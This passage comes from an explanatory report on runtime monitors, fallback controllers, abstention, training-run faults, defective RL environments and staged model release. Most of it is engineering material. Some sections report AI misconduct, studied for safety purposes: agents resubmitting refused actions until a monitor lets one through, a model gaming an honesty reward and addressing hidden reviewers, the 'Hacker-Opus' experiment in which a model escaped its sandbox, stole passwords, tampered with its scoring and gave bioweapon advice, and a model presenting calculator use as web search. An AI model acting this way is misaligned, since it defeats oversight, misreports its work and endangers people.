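The monitor also needs a rule for when to hand control back. If it hands back control as soon as the danger has passed, the system may switch repeatedly between controllers. A "latched" design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, for example until the car has stopped or a person has checked it.

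### What the guarantee depends on

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the system stays safe only if the backup and the monitor run correctly. They also need correct data. With a faulty navigation signal, Auto GCAS could roll the plane upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers added separate checks on the data it receives.

The most important input for a driverless car is the distance to the next obstacle. If the monitor gets that distance from the neural network it is supposed to check, it will miss any cyclist the network misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design that avoids this by using a conventional algorithm on laser scanner data. Engineers can prove that the algorithm detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Detection of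 tall obstacles is therefore guaranteed from farther away than detection of low ones, so the safe top speed depends on the lowest obstacle the car must avoid. With the braking figures above, a guaranteed range of 30 metres would allow about 53 km/h.

That design can override the network only by stopping the car completely, which makes it overcautious. In the new version, the safety software first sends back the constraint that the planned action would violate, and the driving software plans again. The car stops only if the second plan also fails the check.

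Retrying is safe here because, within its stated conditions, the check never approves an unsafe plan. It is much riskier with a monitor that sometimes does. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a monitor that wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions. If a planner keeps submitting unsafe actions until one passes, the chance that one gets through within k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. This assumes that the monitor's errors are independent. If it gave the same verdict on every attempt, retrying would not change the chance.

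As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose determining the whole set of safe actions before looking at any proposed action, and controlling the probability that this set contains even one unsafe action. Language model agents readily rephrase a refused command, so a cruder measure for them is to end the task after one or a few refusals, as Anthropic's real-time classifier does when it blocks an escape attempt.

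*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup's safety with checks while the system runs, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

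### Leaving the operating domain

Some limits of an operating domain are easy to monitor. The National Academies report gives the example of a driving system meant only for motorways in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning shows which road the car is on, and a camera can measure the light and look for fog. However, if the fog detector is a trained model, it will sometimes be wrong, and the car will sometimes keep driving outside its domain.

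Novelty is harder to detect because nobody can list in advance what will be new. Dietterich describes two common methods. One measures the distance from a new input to the nearest training example. The other fits a probability distribution P to the training data and uses −log P(x) as a score, which is high for unusual inputs. Distances between raw pixels mean little, so both methods usually work on the features a neural network computes internally.

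Those features are also the main weakness, because a network learns only the ones it needs for its training task, and these may not separate new things from familiar ones. In an experiment that Dietterich presents, a network trained on six classes of picture was shown pictures from four others. Training had pushed the familiar classes away from the centre of the feature space. Most of the new pictures stayed near the centre, but others landed among the familiar ones, where no detector using these features could pick them out. More varied training data helps, but engineers cannot check before deployment that it varies in all the ways that matter.

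A system can also act on its own uncertainty. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The National Academies committee found that calibration takes comparatively little data, provided the data closely resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. A car with a calibrated detector can respond in proportion to its uncertainty. If it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it can slow down and approach until the detector is more certain.

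Getting a better view is sometimes the only solution. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on every monitor that has to judge a situation from imperfect observations. Suppose two situations call for different actions, such as a plastic bag and a child on a foggy road. Let α be the probability of wrongly allowing the car to drive on, β the probability of stopping it needlessly, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the sensor readings distinguish the two situations. Then

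α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If bags and children produce identical readings, δ is 0, and a monitor that lets the car keep driving for 90% of the bags must also let it keep driving for 90% of the children.

### The price of abstaining

A classifier's reject option is also called abstention. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that if the inputs can change in arbitrary ways, no guarantee is possible without either assumptions about the change or the option to abstain. The drawback of abstaining is that someone else has to handle the withheld cases.

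Two numbers describe the trade-off: coverage, the share of cases that the model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured both for a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten categories. The classifier gave no answer for the pictures where its predicted probabilities were most spread out. The last column is calculated from the error counts.

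| Share of cases answered | Errors among the answers | Withheld cases the model would have got right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16% | 86% |
| 70% | 0.61% | 78% |
| 80% | 1.23% | 70% |
| 90% | 3.12% | 57% |
| 100% | 7.08% | – |

Abstaining on a tenth of the 10,000 test pictures removed 60% of the errors. Further abstentions prevented fewer errors per picture. Reducing coverage from 80% to 50% prevented 90 more errors but sent 3,000 more pictures to someone else.

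Developers can set the threshold with a statistical guarantee if they have labelled examples to test it on. With 1,000 labelled pictures, Gogulapati could guarantee a selective risk of at most 5% while answering 85% of cases. With 250, coverage fell to 71%. The guarantee holds only for pictures from the same source, and the figures come from a single training run with no change in the data.

Calibration does little to improve this trade-off. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that the usual calibration methods rescale a model's confidence but barely change how it ranks cases, so the model abstains on nearly the same cases as before. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks did improve the ranking.

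### Detectors under realistic shifts

Abstention works least well when conditions change, which is when it is most needed. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on artificially degraded images and on cancer slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Results fell further below those of an ideal ordering of predictions as the shift grew stronger, because the models were often confident and wrong.

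Novelty detectors can fail even more badly. Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, tested nine of them on the same unchanged image model. They scored how well each detector told novel pictures from familiar ones, using the area under the curve, as in the sepsis studies. Guessing would score 50%. One popular detector, which compares a picture with the names of the known categories, scored 97.7% on everyday photographs but 31.2% on slides of bowel tissue, where it usually rated familiar pictures as more novel than the novel ones. A detector based on distance from the training data held up better, falling from 93.1% to 79.6%. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) likewise found that the best detector changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings.

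Wisell and Sekeh's own system uses three language model agents to choose detectors for each picture, guided by a small labelled sample from the new setting. Most of the system's performance came from the sample, since choosing detectors at random but weighting them by their results on it scored 76.6%, about the same as the agents' 76.3%. As few as 50 labelled examples were enough to rule out the detectors that pointed the wrong way. A hospital installing a detector could collect that many quickly and would learn more from them than from any published benchmark.

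Published results are often much better when researchers choose the foreign inputs themselves. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, identified side views among front-view chest X-rays with 97.5% accuracy. A lung cancer system in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* scored 96.0% at recognising slides outside its scope, on the same kind of measure that Wisell and Sekeh used.

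However, a clinic needs to know whether the model has failed, and a model can fail on a familiar-looking scan or succeed on a strange one. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* tested failure detection directly, with scans from 73 sites in eight countries. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers needed examples of real failures, which are rare and slow to find when a model is good. Updating the model may mean collecting them again.

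### Safe states

A monitor is useful only if the system has a safe state, a condition in which it can do no serious harm. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles and helicopter-like drones can stop, but an ordinary aeroplane has to keep flying, so its safe state is to circle at a safe height. For other systems, the safe state may be a simpler way of doing the same work.

| System | Usual safe state | When it may not be safe |
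|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Pull over and stop away from traffic | There is no room to stop, or someone is under the car |
| Diagnostic model | Give no answer and pass the case to a doctor | No doctor is free in time |
| Recommender | Show a plain ranking, such as newest first | Harmful posts are among the newest |
| Insulin pump run by a model | Deliver a preset dose | The patient's blood sugar is already low |

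A car can cause harm while moving to its safe state. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, because its software had not detected her underneath. The monitor therefore has to check that the manoeuvre to reach the safe state is safe.

Deferral to a doctor works only if doctors have spare capacity. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (Fransen, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) studies a scheme in which a model rules out cancer only on scans where it is highly confident, and radiologists read the rest. Suppose a hospital plans for the model to defer 10% of its scans, and a new scanner raises this to 40%. The radiologists then have four times as many deferred scans to read, and patients wait.

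### Stopping an agent partway through a task

An agent's safe state depends on how far the task has progressed. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each batch from the old one after copying it. If a monitor stops the agent halfway, neither database is complete and the company cannot serve its customers.

The company can avoid this by changing the order of the steps. The agent copies all the records, a program compares the two databases, and the company switches to the new one but keeps the old one for a month. If the migration stops before the switch, the old database still works. After the switch, staff can go back, although they would have to carry over any new records. Hobbs and colleagues call the equivalent property of a control system "viability", meaning that no action may remove the last safe option.

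Some actions, such as sending an email or a payment, cannot be reliably undone. An agent should pause for approval before taking them, ideally before the first of 300 payments rather than after the 150th. The request should show the actual list of payments, because the agent's summary may repeat the mistake the approver is supposed to catch. When the agent resumes, it must check whether anything changed during the wait, for example whether someone else has paid one of the invoices.

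People asked to approve every small step would soon do so without thinking, so operators also need limits that do not depend on anyone's attention. An agent for the database task could have an access key that lets it read and create records but not delete them, and that expires at the end of the day. Such limits still hold when the monitor misses something. They also reduce the number of states in which stopping the agent could do damage.

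### What false alarms cost

When dangerous events are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is accurate. Let π be the share of actions that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is

sπ ÷ (sπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which one in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor flags 95% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred is real. Reviewing them all at a minute each takes 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. Catching every dangerous action would hardly change the ratio of real to false alarms. To make about half the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%, roughly the rate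 of dangerous actions.

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a model flagged 1,345 cases, 12.4% of the total, for an extra human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women for further tests, which found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 flags. In a simulation, a stricter setting would have flagged only 896 cases and still found 10 of the 11. The screening programme has to decide whether finding one more cancer justifies 449 extra reviews. About 90% of the extra reviews in the study took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds.

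False alarms can also lead people to switch a monitor off. One pilot told the researchers who studied Auto GCAS that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots disable it. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The designers had test pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and concluded from the results that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the system. A lift door that reopens for no reason delays people by a few seconds, so its sensor can be far more sensitive.

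### The limits of human takeover

Many designs name a person as the backup. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often works badly. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator's skills fade because the machine does the routine work, and better automation leaves even less practice for emergencies. Few people can watch a screen attentively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

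People are slow backups by the standard of the switching condition. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no urgency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading, and the slowest driver needed nearly 26. At 20 metres per second, a driver who takes 6.1 seconds and then brakes needs about 155 metres to stop, more than three times the threshold for the automatic backup. People react faster in an emergency, but they may take the wheel before they have understood the traffic. In the 2018 Uber crash, the safety driver was not watching the road.

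A doctor who sees the model's answer first is also a much weaker check than the same doctor working alone. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 80% and 20% of the time.

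The breast screening study is more encouraging. The readers dismissed over half of the extra flags after looking at the women's earlier X-rays, which the model had not used. Reviewers are more likely to correct a system when they have information it lacks. It also helps if doctors record their own opinion before they see the model's.

Many takeover requests may also arrive at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent remote staff requests for confirmation, which piled up while cars stood in the road. A company that plans its staffing for an average day will have too few people when many cars need help at the same time.

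Operators can keep their skills through regular manual work and simulator practice, and designers can give them more time by making the system request a takeover early. But no design should depend on the operator responding. A car that requests a takeover should begin to slow down at once, and pull over by itself if the driver does not respond.

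## Faults in data pipelines and training runs

The monitors and backups described so far protect a system in use, but faults can also enter while a company is still training the model. Some stop the training run, as when a chip fails or the program crashes. Engineers usually know about these within minutes, though the interruption delays training and costs money. Other faults corrupt the run silently while training continues. For example, a chip may return a wrong number, a data field may change its meaning, or a practice task may reward cheating. The effects of these faults can end up in the finished model and so in every copy of it.

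### Checkpoints and the square-root rule

In most large runs, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, so if one fails, they all stop. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the mean time between failures of a typical graphics processor (GPU) at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or about ten years. At that rate, a cluster of 30,000 GPUs would have a failure about every three hours.

Engineers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the run from which they can resume it. A checkpoint holds the model's parameters, the internal state of the training algorithm and the current position in the training data. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing a lot of work at each failure. Let C be the time for which one save holds up training, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a fraction C/T of the time. On average a failure comes halfway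 between two checkpoints, so it destroys T/2 of work once every M. The fraction of time wasted is

C/T + T/(2M).

It is smallest where its derivative with respect to T, −C/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero, which gives

T = √(2CM).

J. W. Young published this rule in 1974, and *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives it in much the same way. Each failure also adds restart time, but this does not depend on T, so it does not affect the best interval.

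*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. That is one every 186 minutes on average. If each save paused training for one minute, the rule would give a best interval of √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes, and saving and lost work would each waste about 5% of the time. The paper also reports more than 90% effective training time, even with restarts, so Meta's saves probably paused training for less than a minute.

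Doubling the interval from its best value increases the waste by only a quarter. Shortening each save helps more than fine-tuning the interval, because the minimum waste is √(2C/M), where C is the time each save blocks training and M is the mean time between failures. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports a 77% cut in the time each save blocks training. By the formula, that would roughly halve both the best interval and the waste.

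*From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) compares the rule with practice on a cluster of 504 GPUs. Failures came every 56.2 hours on average and saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds, so the best interval was 45 minutes. For most of the run the engineers saved every 133.5 minutes, which wasted 2.2% of the time instead of about 1.3%. The average failure destroyed 59 minutes of work, and loading the checkpoint and data at a restart took another 33 minutes. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, and sets the interval at 48 minutes.

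### Recovering without stopping everything

Checkpoints alone are not enough for the largest clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a 100,000-GPU cluster has a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole cluster took up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%, however often checkpoints are saved.

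Their solution is to add redundancy by dividing the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each of which holds the whole model and trains on its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, while the others keep training. The returning replica copies the current state from a healthy one and contributes nothing to that step's update, after which it is identical to the rest. This cut the delay per failure from 10 minutes to 3. The researchers also found no significant loss of model quality, although they extrapolated this from tests on 256 GPUs.

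Google's system similarly drops the failed group of chips and continues at about 97% of full speed, losing tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, instead made checkpoints quick to save. Its system saves one at every step, using less than 0.9% of training time, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It keeps backup copies on machines outside the group most likely to fail together, to guard against common-cause failure.

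| Training run | Chips | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | about 16,000 | over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | 93% |
| Meta, later run | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, full restart after each failure | about 100,000 | 44% (estimate) |
| Meta, with replicas | about 100,000 | 80% |

Companies do not all measure useful time in the same way, so small differences in the table mean little. The Gemini figure comes from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

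### Chips that miscalculate

A chip can also return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The usual cause is a small defect that factory tests missed or that developed as the chip aged. The defect may show only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with certain data patterns. Because the chips in a training run combine their results at every step, one wrong number can spread to the whole model.

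Such errors are rare on any one chip but routine in a large run. In its report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), Google expected these errors to affect training every week or two. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed to them six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training. In Meta's later run on 32,000 GPUs, silent corruption and other numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

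Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, tested 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent errors. They trained the same model on each of them and on a healthy machine, using settings that make healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference was an error. The errors changed the gradient, which determines each update to the model, by at most 5.1%. The training loss, which engineers watch most closely, looked the same as on the healthy machine, but the model's parameters kept drifting further from those on the healthy machine.

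That drift may do no harm. After further training on question-answering tasks, most models from the faulty machines scored about as well as the model from the healthy one. Shuffling the training data would have changed the answers at least as much. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model scored 0% on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%. Other machines had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered. These models trained entirely on faulty machines, so a single bad machine among thousands of good ones would probably have a weaker effect.

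### Finding silent errors

The most reliable method is to repeat a computation and compare the results. When training Gemini 2.5, Google immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums (short numerical summaries) of each chip's intermediate results to locate the fault. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall. The true rate is probably higher, because Ma and colleagues' results suggest that many corrupted steps look normal.

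Repeating a step on the same chip also misses a defect that produces the same wrong number every time. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest a spare worker that repeats a different worker's computation at each step. With 1,000 workers and steps of 20 seconds, the spare would check each worker once every five and a half hours and add 0.1% to the total computation. Google's newest training chip, Ironwood, repeats a random sample of operations on a different part of the same chip when that part would otherwise be idle. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* reports that this has found defective chips that every other test missed.

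Comparing results works only if a healthy chip produces the same result each time. GPUs often do not, because they may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. To make results repeatable in its tests on single machines, Meta had to switch off several features that speed up training.

Checksums can also test a calculation without repeating it. If a chip multiplies matrices A and B to get C, the sum of A's rows, multiplied by B, should equal the sum of C's rows. Checking this takes far less computation than a second multiplication. But rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on a working chip, so the test needs a tolerance, and errors smaller than that tolerance can go undetected. Ma and colleagues found that such checksums did not detect corruption reliably.

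In a known-answer test, a machine runs a small job whose exact result the engineers already know. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study runs these tests when it installs a machine and each time a customer returns one. The tests cannot catch a defect that appears partway through a months-long run, and some of the 15 machines had passed them before going into use.

Researchers are also simulating faults to learn which ones matter. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that errors in the part of a language model that determines which earlier words it attends to cause lasting deviations in training. Protecting mainly the most vulnerable calculations kept training close to normal and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, limited the damage by repeating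 the latest training step whenever an update looked harmful. Both studies used small models, with at most 1.3 billion parameters. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated a GPU down to its logic gates and found that most bit-flip errors change more than one bit, so simulations that flip one bit at a time leave out most of these errors.

Slow error detection also affects checkpointing. At ByteDance, finding one silently faulty machine took more than eight hours of stress testing. If an error goes unnoticed for a time D, engineers have to return to a checkpoint from before it began. With a checkpoint interval of T, they lose D + T/2 of work on average. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that the square-root rule still holds, because D does not depend on T. Saxena and colleagues recommend an interval slightly longer than D, but only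 because their formula rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals. Engineers must also keep enough old checkpoints to cover the delay, which means at least 25 for a delay of eight hours and an interval of 20 minutes. At about 1.3 terabytes each, the size in Lablup's run, these take up about 32 terabytes.

### One bad field, from laboratory to prediction

A data pipeline is the chain of programs that collects, cleans and combines data before a model learns from it or uses it to make predictions. Faults in a pipeline often go unnoticed because the model processes wrong numbers the same way it processes correct ones.

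The basic defence is a schema, which lists each field's type, its permitted values and whether it may be missing. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system for checking data. According to a 2019 blog summary with the same title, the system covered more than 700 pipelines and several petabytes of data a day. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* explains that the software drafts the schema from existing data, and engineers then correct it and manage it as carefully as source code. If an unfamiliar value arrives, an engineer decides whether to add it to the schema.

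The validation tool in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, also checks for drift between successive batches of data and for skew between the training data and the data that the live model receives. Training and live data often differ because different programs prepare them.

As noted earlier, the sepsis model can fail when a laboratory changes its units. For example, a hospital might always have recorded lactate, which can build up in the blood during sepsis, in milligrams per decilitre. If a new analyser reports it in millimoles per litre, a worrying 36 becomes a 4, which looks harmless on the old scale.

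| Stage | What happens | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Import | The program drops the unit and stores "4" | A schema that requires a unit and permits only the old one |
| Preparation | The value passes a range check of 0 to 300 | A drift check on each analyser's results |
| Prediction | The model reports a low risk and raises no alert | A comparison of live values with the training data |
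| Retraining | The new model learns from a mixture of both scales | Lineage records that show which results to convert |

Whether the drift check works depends on how the hospital groups its data. Suppose the average lactate reading is 14. If half the results come from the new analyser, the average falls to about 8, which is hard to miss. If the analyser serves one small ward and supplies only 2% of the results, the average falls to about 13.7, which could easily be normal variation. A separate check for each analyser would reveal the change in both cases.

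A fault does the most harm when it reaches retraining, because it then passes from the data into the model. The new model may learn that lactate is a poor predictor of sepsis, and correcting the units afterwards will not change what it has learned. To repair the model, the hospital needs lineage records, which show where each piece of data came from, which programs changed it and which models learned from it. Training runs need similar records. At Meta, a small file saved at every step marks each GPU's position in the data, so that a restarted replica neither skips nor repeats any. Engineers used a record of which server held which parameters to find the machine responsible for the 32 corrupted parameters.

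Checks can also introduce errors. If the import program rejects the unfamiliar unit, it may record the result as missing. Pipelines commonly replace missing values with a default, and *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* warns that a badly chosen default can change a model's predictions. If the default is a normal lactate reading, the sick patient again looks healthy. Checks can also raise too many false alarms. With 1,000 fields and a daily false-alarm rate of 1% per field, there would be an average of ten a day.

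### Data cascades

Automatic checks cover only the expectations that somebody has written down, and many organisations give this work little attention. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) gives early evidence of the consequences, based on interviews with 53 people who were building AI for high-stakes uses in India, East and West Africa and the United States. It defines a "data cascade" as a series of events in which a problem with data causes growing harm at later stages, and reports that 92% of those interviewed had experienced at least one. The cascades were "invisible, delayed, but often avoidable", and the researchers blamed ordinary working practices that undervalue data quality. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* lists cancer detection, landslide detection and loan allocation among the affected fields.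 The interviews show that many practitioners have met the problem, but they don't measure what share of projects it harms or how badly.

ByteDance's records show why data faults remain hard to diagnose even with good engineering. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 148 incidents in which a calculation produced an invalid value ("not a number"). Bad data, a programming mistake or a faulty chip can each cause this, so engineers cannot identify the cause from the symptom alone. Engineers also stopped runs 9,582 times to change code or data, and a failure just after such a change could come from the change or the hardware.

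### Training environments as defective data

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on training environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. As with any other training data, their quality matters. An environment is defective if a model can earn full marks by cheating, or if it cannot earn them with an honest solution.

Anthropic has described such defects in its own training. In February 2026, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company returned to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, discarding three days of training. It needed to change the training environments as well, because repeating the same steps would probably have produced the same habits. After a chip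 failure, by contrast, engineers can replace the chip and repeat the same steps.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real thinking. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated them only after repair. Environments and rewards now have to meet an agreed specification, much as data has to match a schema.

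Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so defective environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. A second reviewer could also re-examine a random sample of dismissals. If a sample of 100 contained no mistakes, the share of wrong dismissals would be below about 3% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

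Developers can also use known-answer tests on environments, checking before training starts that a correct solution passes and that a known cheat fails. The first check would have caught the programming problem in Vaid's experiments, where every correct program failed a faulty test. The second check is weaker because it covers only cheats that somebody has thought of, and a model may find others during training.

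### The 80-environment experiment

Anthropic deliberately trained a model, "Hacker-Opus", on 80 defective environments to find out what effects such environments can have (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*). All 80 were real environments that a model had exploited in an earlier run or that reviewers had found to be exploitable.

In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole passwords and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked even after finding notes from an earlier agent that had considered such an attack and stopped for ethical reasons. It also tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The model the researchers started from never carried out an unauthorised attack in these simulations.

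The experiment is strong evidence that heavy exposure to exploitable tasks can make a model dangerous, but weaker evidence about normal training, where such tasks are a minority. Anthropic suspects that defective environments contributed to the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, though its production models misbehaved less in the simulations. Any long training on difficult tasks might make a model more persistent, so a stricter comparison would use a model trained for equally long on 80 sound environments.

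Other studies have found weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated an earlier Anthropic experiment with openly available models, and only some of the wider misbehaviour appeared. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found no egregious misalignment when models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. A model can evidently learn to cheat on tasks without becoming dangerous elsewhere, but nobody yet knows how many defective environments a training run can tolerate.

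Testing the finished model may not reveal the damage either. Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved wherever there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaviour, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. One of the researchers remarks that it is very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that the model is misaligned. The loss curves on Ma and colleagues' faulty machines similarly looked normal. A developer therefore has a better chance of finding such a fault by inspecting the training environments and records than by testing the model afterwards.

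## Staged release and rollback

Some models pass every test but show faults once people use them. Software teams have long had the same problem with ordinary programs, so they release a change in steps, watch its effects, and keep the old version ready so they can return to it, which is called rolling back.

### Releasing a change in steps

Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that new programs and new settings trigger most of the company's incidents. The first precaution is versioning, which means numbering every release and keeping what is needed to reproduce it. Engineers then know exactly what is running and can restore what ran before. Google also advises keeping each change small, because a release that bundles many changes is harder to diagnose and undo.

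The new version may first run in shadow mode, as the sepsis model did, with nobody using its outputs. Next, the team sends it a small share of real traffic, called the "canary", and uses the rest as a control. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. The small share limits the harm to users but makes the fault hard to see in the overall figures, so the team has to track each version separately.

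The team also sets stop conditions. If the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's, a program pauses the release or rolls it back. Google suggests tracking at most a dozen measurements. Even twelve can be too many if the limits are tight. If each measurement has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of harmless releases will set off at least one false alarm.

Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* cites an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. At CloudKitchens, over 80% of service releases now go through a canary, and Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, expect companies to need canaries more as AI writes more of their code.

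### Replaying old conversations

Shadow running doesn't work well for a chatbot because users reply to the answer they saw, so the shadow conversation stops making sense after one exchange. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. Researchers take past conversations, remove the old model's last answer, and have the new model write a replacement that no user sees. Other models then check the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

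Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release. The new models also seemed unable to recognise the replays as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of conventional tests.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues could not show that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The method did better on misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, predicting the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts that OpenAI already used. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator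 but presents this as a web search.

Agents are even harder to test in shadow mode, because a shadow agent with real tools would repeat real actions, such as sending every email twice. The researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using the original transcript and a copy of the code from the time. When a model was given pairs of real and simulated runs, it did no better than chance at identifying the real ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before its release, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

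### How many users a trial needs

Let p be the share of users who suffer a particular harm during the trial period with the old version, and suppose that the new version multiplies this share by r. Among n trial users, the old version would harm about np, with a standard deviation of √(np). The team sets its alarm 1.64 standard deviations above np, a level that an unchanged harm rate would exceed only 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of setting off the alarm, the new version's expected count, rnp, has to lie another 0.84 of its own standard deviations higher:

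rnp − np = 1.64√(np) + 0.84√(rnp).

Solving for n gives

n = (1.64 + 0.84√r)² ÷ ((r − 1)²p).

This comes to about 8/p for a doubling of the harm and 29/p for a rise of one half.

| Harm rate with the old version | Users needed to detect a doubling | Users needed to detect a rise of one half |
|---|---|---|
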